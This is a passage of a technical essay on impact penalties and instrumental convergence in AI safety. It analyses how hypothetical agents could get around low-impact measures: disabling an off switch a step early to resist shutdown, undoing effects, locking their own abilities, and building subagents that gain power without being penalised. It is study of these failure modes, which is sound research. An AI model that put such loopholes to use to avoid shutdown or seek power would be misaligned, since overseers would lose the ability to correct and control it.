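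The claim about most objectives depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions send the agent there. Designers could then remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. If we object that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can't learn much about shutdown from the number of states either.

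Filan raised a similar puzzle about Pac-Man on AXRP. If the final screen shows the score, many final screens are possible, and an average-optimal agent tends to stay alive to reach them. Turner agreed that this tendency can vanish if every game ends with the same blank screen. Filan didn't expect a smart agent's survival to depend on the design of a screen. Turner suggested modelling such cases with an agent that values the future highly but still discounts it.

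The third premise is the weakest. The theorems are about how many rearrangements of an objective's values make power worth seeking, and a penalised objective is not a random draw from those rearrangements. Rearranging its values moves the deductions onto harmless states, so the result is no longer an impact penalty. Most rearrangements may well make power worth seeking even if the original objective does not. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions and that some rearrangements are likelier than others, but add that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find.

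Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on its actual values, which favour being off. He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her increases the number of rearrangements under which he would do something terrible, but doesn't make him more likely to do it. He believes a capable system with reasonable training would not easily have ended up with rearranged values.

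As evidence, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task. In any case, an impact penalty is meant for agents whose values the designers don't trust.

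*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown reduces how much of the goal it achieves, so the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown. This defence of instrumental convergence doesn't depend on how common such goals are, and it avoids both the objection about random draws and the Dreamland problem. But *The Veto Variable* concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict behaviour without knowing its size. The size is crucial for a penalised agent because the penalty may outweigh the incentive.

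Tarsney also defends part of the thesis. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function that doesn't favour any outcome in advance, and finds that power is then a convergent goal under several definitions. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options, so in many situations we can't predict an agent's choice from its interest in power without knowing something about its final goals. The prediction is more reliable when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome will do well under almost any utility function.

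Impact limits matter most when an agent could gain near-absolute power. A penalised objective violates Tarsney's assumption because the penalty singles out certain outcomes in advance. But the unpenalised part of the objective would still give the agent a very strong incentive to seek that power, so a bound on the task utility is especially important.

### How much power, and at whose expense

The fourth premise moves from power in the formal sense to large effects on people. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of convergence often conflate: power may improve an agent's chances of reaching its goals, the agent may therefore pursue power, and it may pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people,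 fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals, since it may care a little about the people who live in them.

Like Thorstad's scruples, an impact penalty gives the agent something to lose by robbing the bank. But the penalty depends on what the designer chose to measure, whereas the scruples concern the people in the bank. If the measure misses some method of gaining power, the agent incurs no penalty for using it and is back in the first row of the table. For example, if the penalty covered only two of three ways into the larger branch, the agent would take the third.

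The formal definition of power also doesn't settle who, if anyone, loses when an agent gains power. An agent with more power in this sense is better placed to achieve its goals, which might include helping people. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that instrumental rationality produces some biases even in agents with randomly selected desires, including a bias toward leaving less to chance. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people. Disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

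On AXRP, Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on this question. They studied games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, and measured each player's power by how well that player could do against the others' current strategies. Two bad chess players are both powerful because each could beat the other by playing perfectly, so their combined power is larger than the fixed total. If both play as well as possible against each other, their combined power equals the total, and neither can have more unless the other has less. Turner thinks the real world is competitive enough for an AI's easiest gains to come largely from other people, but he had no formal result for games in which everyone can benefit.

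### Would the agent keep its penalty?

Goal preservation is one of Bostrom's convergent values, and Gallow also finds a bias toward it. Preserving its goals gives an agent a reason to resist having its task reward corrected, but also a reason to keep its penalty.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it neglects the means to a goal it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to that goal. They accept that an agent that thinks an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to become an agent that pursues it. But the convergence thesis is supposed to hold whatever the agent's goals are, so its defenders can't assume that the agent has such a belief.

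If *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is right, a penalised agent has less reason to resist correction, but it also has no instrumental reason to keep the penalty. One reply in the discussion of that paper is that AI systems may use their present values to judge the whole future, including the time after those values have changed, and so would see a change of goals as a loss. This seems to describe an AUP agent that plans ahead, because it adds up later rewards under its present objective. The timing problem therefore hardly applies to that design. It also doesn't affect the results about shutdown and end states, because the reward function never changes in them.

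### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner argued for AUP from the link between goals and power. His *catastrophic convergence conjecture* is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An unaligned goal is one whose optimal policies aren't what people want. If power-seeking is what makes such goals catastrophic, then an agent penalised for gaining power should have no reason to cause a catastrophe, even if its designers don't know what people value and its task reward is badly wrong.

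A commenter in *Human values are complicated and fragile* pointed out that the conjecture, as worded, doesn't support this conclusion. The conjecture is that unaligned goals usually lead to catastrophe because of power-seeking. The case for AUP depends on a different claim, that whenever the optimal policy for a non-malicious goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. The commenter took this to be what Turner meant.

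The stronger claim still covers only catastrophes that an agent causes as a means to its goal. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant can finish each batch one step sooner by releasing a toxic by-product into a river instead of neutralising it, and the poison reaches a city downstream. The agent releases the by-product to save a step, and gains no resources or protection against shutdown. As with the vase in the distant house, a penalty on gaining power would not deter it. The conjecture allows for such cases because it claims only a tendency, but even one of them could be a catastrophe.

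Even if the agent would cause a catastrophe only to gain power, the penalty still has to detect the gain. Turner imagines a device that would prevent this by keeping every auxiliary value at its default level. The conjecture therefore supports penalising power itself, but leaves open whether any formula measures power well enough. Analysing what a particular design makes useful would provide a different kind of evidence, as in Cohen and Hutter's result that change is useless to their pessimistic agent.

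Turner has qualified both the theorems and the case for AUP. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he withdrew the general claim that agents tend to seek states with more control over the future, because one of the relationships he had shown was partly tautological. On AXRP in 2021, he said that the theorems alone shouldn't change anyone's estimate of real-world risk very much, since they assume optimal policies and full observation. He remained worried about the risk. In his 2022 thesis, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

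He also told Filan that he now doubted there was a clean way to stop a utility-maximising agent from taking power. He thought the most promising approach was to penalise the agent for becoming much more able to achieve its main goal, but not for achieving it.

The fork shows why this distinction is hard to draw. Suppose again that doing nothing leads to the single end state, which pays u, and that the best reward in the larger branch is M. If M is greater than u, taking the larger branch raises what the agent can attain under its main goal by M − u, so the penalty is λ(M − u) and the net gain is (1 − λ)(M − u). For any λ below 1, the agent takes the larger branch exactly as often as an agent with no penalty, and for any λ above 1 it never does. Lowering λ until the agent becomes useful would therefore switch it directly from doing nothing to pursuing its goal without restriction, as Armstrong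 and Levinstein feared.

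## Delayed effects in impact penalties

In most of the examples so far, the effect came at the next step, as when the robot walked into the vase and broke it, or the agent left the fork and arrived at an end state. Many real effects take longer, and a penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline can miss them.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Suppose the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is still whole, as it would be if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty is small. When the vase is about to break, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent is never penalised for the breakage.

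The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues makes the same point with a vase that an agent drops from a high-rise building. The timing of the penalty in that case depends on the measure used. Reachability and attainable utility are based on what the best policy could achieve from a given state. If the agent can't catch the falling vase, it loses access to every state with a whole vase as soon as it lets go, so it is penalized immediately. In the belt example, the agent could still lift the vase off, so putting it there removes almost none of the agent's options. Penalties on lost options therefore don't capture a delayed effect that the agent could still prevent but won't.

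If the agent put the vase on the belt only to free its hands, the vase's later breakage is a by-product. Delay can also make it hard to see that an effect is a means to the agent's goal.

### Disabling the switch one step early

Turner and colleagues consider an agent that someone will switch off unless it disables the off switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is running. With γ = 0.996, the value they used in their experiments, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

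An agent that disables the switch at step 1 can attain all 250. Turner and colleagues put the value of doing nothing at step 1 at γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because the best policy for the auxiliary reward would simply disable the switch at step 2. The penalty for disabling it at step 1 is therefore 250 − 249 = 1, whereas a comparison with being off would give 250. (Strictly, the agent is running throughout in both cases, so both values should be 250 and the penalty 0. The conclusion is the same.)

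With a penalty weight of 0.67 and a scale of 249, the deduction is 0.003. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, so a deduction this small will not deter it. Waiting until step 2 would bring a much larger penalty, because doing nothing at that point leads straight to shutdown. The agent avoids almost all of that penalty by acting one step earlier than it has to.

The same thing happens in the earlier example with γ = 0.9, where the robot had to give up 11.5 to disable its off switch and shutdown was one step away. If shutdown is two steps away, the robot can attain 10 under "whole" whether or not it disables the switch now. Under "broken", it can attain 8.1 if it disables the switch now and 7.29 if it waits. The deduction falls to 0.67 × 0.81/17.29 = 0.03.

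This is why the model-free version of AUP, which looks only one step ahead, failed the Correction test. In this case, the one-step comparison does not detect that the agent disables the switch as a means to its goal.

Some recent methods still compare actions at a single step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses the difference in Q-value between an action and a no-op. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) compare several overseers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious default, so a delayed effect counts only if the overseers foresee it.

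### Inaction rollouts

The usual way to account for delayed effects is the inaction rollout. Suppose the agent's last action led to state s, and a no-op would have led to s′. A model of the environment simulates what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing further, and the penalty depends on how the two futures differ.

In the example of the vase on the belt, the vase is broken after two steps in one future and whole in the other. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running in the future where it disabled the switch and is off in the other, because the simulated agent also does nothing at step 2. The difference in attainable utility is then close to 250 instead of 1.

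The agent receives the penalty for a delayed effect once, when it sets the effect in motion. If the agent does nothing at the next step, the two new rollouts are identical, so it receives no further penalty.

Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which was step 9 in their gridworlds. This is easy to compute, but it can miss effects that come after that time. Krakovna and colleagues instead use all later times, giving less weight to the more distant ones. They replace the value V_x(s) of a state with its *rollout value*

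RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_x(s_k)

where s_k is the state after k no-ops from s, and the sum starts at k = 0. V_x(s) is either the reachability of state x or the attainable utility under auxiliary reward x. In a deterministic environment, the rollout value also satisfies

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · V_x(s) + γ · RV_x(I(s))

where I(s) is the state after one no-op. (The published formula multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which doesn't match the definition.) If nothing changes unless the agent acts, I(s) is s itself, and the rollout value is just V_x(s).

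Let γ be 0.9, and let V be 1 while the agent could still end up with a whole vase and 0 once the vase is broken. We can work backwards from the breakage:

- With the vase broken, RV = 0.
- One step earlier, RV = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.
- Two steps earlier, just after the agent has put the vase on the belt, RV = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

If the agent had left the vase where it was, RV would be 1. The penalty before weighting is therefore 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, while a one-step comparison gives 1 − 1 = 0.

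If an effect happens n steps later and the agent could prevent it until then, the rollout value falls by γⁿ. The table shows how much of this loss each method counts.

| Steps until the effect | One-step comparison | Single comparison at step 9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | less than 0.001 | 0.13 |

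Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference to their results as long as the rollout covered the relevant events. But their episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and the off switch took effect after two. Suppose instead that shutdown comes at step 50 and the rollout ends at step 9. An agent that has done nothing until then can still disable the switch at step 10, so its attainable utility at step 9 is almost the same as if it had disabled the switch at step 1. Disabling the switch at step 1 therefore incurs almost no penalty. The agent has the same reason to disable it as before, so the rollout is again too short for the penalty to capture an action taken as a means to the agent's goal.

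Side effects can also occur after the rollout ends. Suppose an agent lights a fuse to get light, and this causes an explosion ten steps later. If the agent could still put out the fuse at step 9, a comparison at that step would miss the explosion.

The discounted sum has no fixed cut-off, but very late effects hardly count. A designer could choose a rollout discount closer to 1, but the model would then have to stay accurate further into the future. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists as one problem with this kind of baseline that it is difficult to make the window long enough.

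### The open door

Even a rollout that is long enough can leave the agent with no reason to stop an effect it has started. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to go to the store, which requires opening the door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

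When the agent opens the door, the rollout from the new state ends with a broken vase. The vase survives in the other rollout, where the door stays shut, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage immediately. Once it is outside with the door open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent can walk away without further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the first penalty. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, saving the vase is another departure from the default and adds a second penalty.

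The table compares the total penalties, counting the vase as an impact of 1 and ignoring discounting and the door itself. The last column uses the inaction baseline.

| | Stepwise baseline, losses only | Stepwise baseline, all changes | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close the door | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, no penalty weight makes the agent both go to the store and close the door, because closing the door takes time and never lowers the penalty. If the weight is low, the agent goes to the store and leaves the door open, and if it is high, the agent stays at home.

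The consequences are worse when a car accelerates toward a crossing where a pedestrian is about to step into the road. The car incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is what will happen if the car does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake.

In the door example, the agent opens the door to get to the store, and the broken vase is a by-product of leaving the door open. The penalty gives the agent a reason to protect the vase only while it is deciding whether to open the door. After that, the agent has no reason to break the vase or to save it.

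### Comparing with the start of the episode

Krakovna and colleagues call using the stepwise inaction baseline *stepwise mode* and using the inaction baseline *initial mode*. They recommend initial mode because it compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never left the house. The vase would then be whole, so the agent can lower its penalty by closing the door to protect it.

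But initial mode also brings back the offsetting seen in the Vase environment, where the agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door is offsetting too, since in both cases the agent undoes its own earlier action. The tasks differ, however, because the agent opened the door only to get to the store but took the vase off the belt specifically to save it. Initial mode creates an incentive to offset in both cases, and stepwise mode removes it.

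The two modes therefore fail in different ways. In stepwise mode, the vase in the house breaks as a by-product of the agent's actions, whereas in initial mode the agent puts the other vase back on the belt, where it breaks, to lower its penalty.

Rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is whole would make offsetting less attractive, but for the reasons given earlier, Lindner and colleagues don't accept this as a general solution. They consider the problem unsolved and call for a new baseline.

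If the agent earns rewards only rarely, another option is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time it earns one. Taking the vase off the belt earns a reward, so the new baseline has the vase safely off the belt, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Opening the door earns no reward, so the agent still has a reason to close it. The designer would need rollouts at each restart. Without them, if the agent earned its reward at the store before the wind rose, the new baseline would include the open door. If the task gives a small reward at every step, the baseline also restarts at every step, which is the same as stepwise mode.

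Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, proposed a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the agent pays

γ · d_(t+1) − d_t

at each step, where d_t is the distance between the actual state and the baseline at time t. The agent thus pays when it moves away from the baseline and gets a refund when it returns. When we discount these payments and add them up over T steps, each distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Since the first distance is zero, the total is γ^T · d_T.

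With this penalty and an inaction baseline, an agent that opens the door and closes it again ends with no net penalty. An agent that leaves the door open is penalized for the damage only if the vase breaks before the episode ends. If the wind breaks the vase later, the penalty doesn't include the breakage unless the designer adds a rollout from the final state. An agent that puts the rescued vase back on the belt also ends with no net penalty, so this method doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of offsetting either.

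The longer an agent has been running, the more harm offsetting can do. Naiff and Goel point out that people may have made decisions based on a change the agent made long ago. Suppose an agent built a bridge ten years ago, and people have since moved their homes and businesses to the far side. In the inaction baseline there is no bridge, so the agent would have a reason to demolish it. Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for people's responses to the agent, because it starts from the current state of the world, including what people have done since the agent acted.

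### Plans cut off after one action

An inaction rollout judges an action as if the agent would never act again. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent can't prepare for its landing, so the penalty may include damage that the agent would easily avoid. The agent at the door is also penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it intends to close it again. In both cases the predicted harm is a by-product and may never happen.

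There is some reason to judge plans this way, since people may want to switch the agent off at any moment, and a plan that is harmless only if completed becomes dangerous when they do. An agent carrying something fragile should probably avoid routes where a sudden stop would make it drop its load. But many ordinary tasks involve actions that are safe only because of what follows them, and lowering the penalty weight to permit these actions also weakens the penalty on everything else.

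Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction. The definition of a rollout allows this because the simulated agent can follow any fixed policy, as *(In)action rollouts* notes. Suppose the agent plans to open the door, close it and go to the store. If the rollout after opening the door follows this plan, the vase survives and the agent receives no penalty.

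However, this may not make the agent close the door. Once the agent is outside, the inaction baseline includes a broken vase, so walking away incurs no penalty and is quicker than closing the door. An agent that decides afresh at each step will therefore abandon its plan. If it can foresee this, the rollout will include the vase breaking, and the agent will be penalized for the breakage when it opens the door, as before.

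The agent would have to commit to several steps at once. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares the result with τ steps of inaction. If this window is long enough to include the gust of wind, the plan that closes the door has the lower penalty. This is equivalent to restarting the inaction baseline at the beginning of each window. The agent can therefore still offset the results of its task within a window, and the comparison can still miss effects that come after the window ends.

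Naiff and Goel think allowing short-term offsetting might be an acceptable compromise. It is useful when it leads the agent to close doors, and they expect even undesirable offsetting to do limited harm over a short period. The vase on the conveyor belt is an exception, because the agent can take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back within a few steps.

### Agents that gain by limiting themselves

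The agent at the door is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that its later preferences conflict with its earlier ones. When planning, it prefers to close the door, but once outside, it prefers to walk away. An agent like this can gain by restricting its own future choices. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward in a fixed environment can't, because having more options never makes it do worse.

A penalty on changes in ability can also give an agent a reason to limit itself, even by removing options it would never use. Suppose a robot's one auxiliary goal is to pick up a red cup, and its attainable utility for that goal is γⁿ when it is n steps from the cup, with γ = 0.9. The robot starts 12 steps from the cup, passes within two steps of it on the way to its real goal, and ends 12 steps away. Its attainable utility rises from 0.28 to 0.81, then falls back to 0.28. The penalty counts both the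 rise and the fall, so it totals 1.06 before weighting and scaling. If the robot discounts later penalties at the same rate, the total as valued at the start is 0.44.

Now suppose the robot can lock its own arm for 40 steps without losing any time. It then needs at least 40 steps to pick up the cup, so its attainable utility drops to 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.01, and the penalty is 0.28 − 0.01 = 0.27. But while the arm is locked, the robot's position doesn't affect how soon it could pick up the cup, so it can walk past without further penalty. The robot therefore locks its arm, although it was never going to touch the cup.

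Locking the arm saves the robot 0.44 − 0.27 = 0.17, so anyone who controlled the lock could make the robot give up almost that much reward to use it, even though locking the arm doesn't help with its task.

Locking the arm can have bad consequences later, even though a designer might welcome an agent that gives up abilities it doesn't need. Suppose a vase topples beside the robot 20 steps later, and the robot would have caught it if its arm had been free. The robot locked its arm to lower the penalty, and the vase broke as a by-product.

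The same incentive arises without the stepwise baseline. If the penalty compared the robot's current abilities with its starting abilities, the robot would gain from any device that kept the cup exactly as hard to get as it was at the start. The incentive exists because the penalty depends on what the robot could do, so the robot can change its later penalties by changing its own abilities. A penalty on the state of the world alone, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of coarse quantities, gives the robot no such reason to lock its arm.

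We could also treat the locked arm as part of the state of the world instead of as a restriction on the robot's choices. The robot's preferences would then be formally consistent over time, but it would still lock its arm.

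## Effects brought about through a second agent

The robot with the locked arm lowers its penalty by giving up an ability. In a series of posts in early 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could also lower its penalty by building a *subagent*, a second agent that acts in its place. If the penalty measures only what the first agent can do, the subagent can become powerful without increasing the penalty.

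Armstrong calls an impact measure *indexical* if it depends on what one particular agent is able to do. Attainable utility is indexical because it is the most reward that agent could obtain. Relative reachability is also indexical because it depends on which states the agent could reach. Twenty billion questions is non-indexical because it uses facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, whose values are the same whichever agent changed them.

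### The robot that may not teleport

Armstrong's first example, in *Appendix*, is a grid with a very long corridor. The task reward is 1 when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves line the corridor, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer adds an auxiliary reward of 1 for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The penalty is how much an action changes the robot's attainable utility for the red button, compared with a no-op at the same step.

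Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot two moves from an alcove needs two moves and a teleport to reach the red button, so its attainable utility is 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving a step closer raises this to 0.81, for a penalty of 0.081 before weighting. Moving a step away lowers it to 0.656, for a penalty of 0.073. If the penalty weight is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest alcove, and never learns to teleport.

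If spare parts are within reach, the robot can assemble a second robot without changing its distance from the alcoves, so its attainable utility stays at 0.729 and it incurs no penalty. It has to program the second robot so that switching it on neither helps nor hinders the first robot's attempts to reach the red button. From then on the first robot does nothing, and the second walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button, which takes three turns. If walking the corridor takes 50 turns and building takes 5, the task reward arrives after 8 turns instead of 50 and is worth 0.43 instead of 0.005.

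*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that the stepwise inaction baseline lets a subagent undermine every impact measure. Once the first agent takes only no-ops, the actual state and the baseline state are identical in a deterministic world, so the distance between them is zero under any measure, including the "twenty billion questions" measure.

The agent can then be penalized only for building the subagent. The twenty billion questions measure doesn't penalize a subagent that hasn't yet changed anything on the list, and neither does relative reachability, unless its states describe the agents in detail. The attainable utility penalty is harder to avoid, because a new subagent usually makes its builder more capable. But to avoid it, the builder needs only one construction method that leaves its own measured abilities unchanged.

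### Gaining and losing power under the inaction baseline

The inaction baseline closes this loophole for non-indexical measures, because whatever the subagent changes is still a difference from a world in which the first agent never acted, even if the first agent does nothing after creating the subagent.

For indexical measures, the outcome depends on whether the penalty applies to gaining or losing abilities. Armstrong shows this with a second grid, where the agent starts eight turns from a red button. Its attainable utility for that button is 0.9⁸ = 0.43, which remains the baseline throughout. Suppose the penalty applies only to gains, so that at each step it is max(V − 0.43, 0), where V is the agent's current attainable utility. A short corridor leads to the blue button but passes directly beside the red one, where V is 0.9. A long, winding corridor never comes within eight turns of the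 red button.

| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Task reward | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | at least 1.7 |
| Walk the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Build a subagent in 5 turns and send it down the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

Building the subagent is the best plan, and would be for any building time under 19 turns. The penalty depends only on the first agent, which is still eight turns from the red button when the subagent is one turn away.

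To get this result, the first agent has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed orders, the first agent could have it press the red button, and V would rise to 0.9. The first agent therefore hard-wires the subagent's behaviour early, before an option to reprogram it can count as a new ability.

The subagent is still under some restriction. If the red button lay across the short corridor, the subagent would have to step on it, and the first agent could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so V would climb toward 1 as the subagent approached. The subagent is therefore allowed to become able to press the button but not to press it, whereas the first agent is not even allowed to become able to. Armstrong describes attainable utility as turning into something like twenty billion questions. This is probably a poor substitute, though, because the twenty billion quantities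 were meant to react to any attempt at expansion, and nobody chose the auxiliary rewards for that purpose.

Suppose instead that the penalty applies only to losses, as it does in relative reachability. In another grid, the agent starts 15 turns from the red button, with an attainable utility of 0.21, and the subagent has no legs. If the agent gives its own legs to an independent subagent, its attainable utility drops to 0 and it incurs a penalty of 0.21. It avoids the penalty only if the subagent would go to the red button when told to, so it can build a subagent without penalty only as an extension of itself. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) makes a similar prediction for a penalty on losing abilities, such as the ability to produce electric cars. In an uncertain environment with limited resources, the agent should have an incentive to build only subagents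 that it can easily stop or redirect.

The general result follows from comparing three values for an auxiliary reward: the baseline value V₀; V₁, the most the first agent can attain given how its subagent will respond; and V₂, the most the two could attain if both tried. Since V₂ is at least V₁, the pair's loss V₀ − V₂ is at most the agent's loss V₀ − V₁, so a penalty on the agent's losses also covers the pair's. The pair's gain V₂ − V₀ can be far larger than the agent's gain V₁ − V₀. The penalty on the agent's gains doesn't limit the pair's gain, only what the two actually attain, which can't exceed V₁.

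A penalty on all changes, as in AUP, combines both conditions, so the agent and subagent together can gain power but not lose it. The agent then needs exactly the right degree of control over the subagent. If the baseline is eight turns from the red button and only the subagent can walk, the subagent must stay close enough to press the button within eight turns of an order, and must take all eight turns to do so. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash along with a bank card.

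His verdicts on the three measures are as follows.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without penalty? | Penalty neutralised, stepwise baseline | Penalty neutralised, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The last two rows differ because one measure counts only losses and the other also counts gains, not because one uses states and the other rewards. A version of relative reachability that also counted gains would fail in the same way as attainable utility. Armstrong remarks that the opposite result would have been better for low impact. Relative reachability, the penalty that withstands subagents, does not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch.

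Subagents can also undermine relative reachability indirectly. Naiff and Goel point out that a subagent still lets the agent gain power, and a powerful enough agent can do drastic things while keeping every state reachable. For example, an agent that can rebuild any city would incur little reachability penalty for demolishing one. They expect extra power to weaken the "twenty billion questions" measure less than it weakens relative reachability.

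### What rollouts add

Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts whether or not subagents are involved. When an agent builds a subagent, the rollout simulates whatever the subagent does while the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for those effects when it switches the subagent on.

On her account, the teleporter example escapes the penalty because the second robot never goes to the red button and the auxiliary reward counts only presses by the first robot. If the reward counted presses by anyone, and the second robot did press the button, the rollout would show this. A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that a subagent is bound to trigger, such as one for being in any state other than the starting state.

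Armstrong answered that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. His results for that baseline then apply, so the second robot may not press the red button but may still learn to teleport. He also argued that the subagent must incur a larger penalty than the alternatives, not just some penalty, because designers will set the weight low enough for the agent to do something useful. For example, a reward for leaving the starting state wouldn't single out the subagent, since almost any useful action would trigger it too.

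Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters, and added a reason why building a subagent might incur the smaller penalty. On a winding road, a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the driver each time it steers, because doing nothing would lead to a crash. An agent that builds a subagent to drive is penalised once and avoids the repeated penalties. She considered this a general flaw in inaction rollouts that needed fixing.

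Armstrong also looked for a way around the rollouts. Suppose the simulated agent follows some fixed policy other than inaction. The subagent can then keep every auxiliary value where it should be while its builder follows that policy, and act freely when the builder does nothing, since it knows it isn't in the simulated case. After a reader found a flaw in an earlier version, Armstrong accepted that this doesn't fully work when the simulated policy is inaction, because the idle builder is then doing exactly what the simulation assumes. The exchange therefore left a narrower problem than the failure of every measure, which is that good rollouts count the subagent's effects but mostly miss its power.

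### Penalising gains in the agent's own goal

One fix is to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but this requires defining a subagent. Armstrong points out that the robot could roll a boulder down the short corridor. Momentum prevents the boulder from turning toward the red button, just as programming prevents the subagent from doing so, and it is hard to say why only the subagent "could have" turned. Measuring what anyone could achieve would avoid the need for a definition, but it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

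Turner proposed a different repair in February 2020. An agent seeks power in order to achieve its own goal, so he replaced the auxiliary goals with the task reward R itself. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V\*(s_a)] − E[V\*(s_∅)], 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

where s_a is the next state after action a, s_∅ is the next state after a no-op, and V\* and Q\* are the best attainable values under R. The numerator leaves out the reward for the present step, since the agent is supposed to earn reward and should pay only for becoming better placed to earn more. Decreases are free, so the agent can use up an opportunity without paying for its loss. The denominator is what the agent would sacrifice by doing nothing for one step. Turner chose it because a very capable agent's attainable utility may hardly change from step to step, and the penalty should not vanish when the changes are small.

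He argues for the design on the grounds that the penalty can only reduce reward, so the most the agent can attain under the penalised objective never exceeds V\*(s), the most it can attain under R. A device that got around the measure by holding V\* down, as another could by keeping auxiliary values level, would also limit what the agent could achieve for itself. Turner noted a gap in this argument, since the penalised value can still rise until it meets V\*.

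He tested the formula in Correction, the gridworld with an off switch. An agent with the original one-step AUP penalty disabled the switch at any penalty weight up to 1, while an agent with the new formula did so only at weights up to 0.125.

Krakovna objected that this formula sets the task reward directly against the penalty, so the agent will probably either do nothing or simply optimise the task, depending on λ. The agent at the fork behaved that way under a simpler penalty on gains in its main goal, and Turner's scaling doesn't prevent it. Suppose doing nothing leads to a state worth 0.2, a modest plan to one worth 0.5 and a drastic plan to one worth 0.9, with no discounting and no reward at the present step. The denominator is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so after the penalty the drastic plan is worth 0.9 − λ and the modest one 0.5 − 0.43λ. The drastic plan is best when λ is below 0.7 and doing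 nothing is best when λ is above it, so the agent never strictly prefers the modest plan.

If the modest plan instead yields its 0.5 reward immediately, the agent prefers it at any λ above 0.4, because the penalty ignores present reward. But a drastic plan that yielded its reward immediately would also escape the penalty. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, observed that the formula is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whatever reward is available at the next step.

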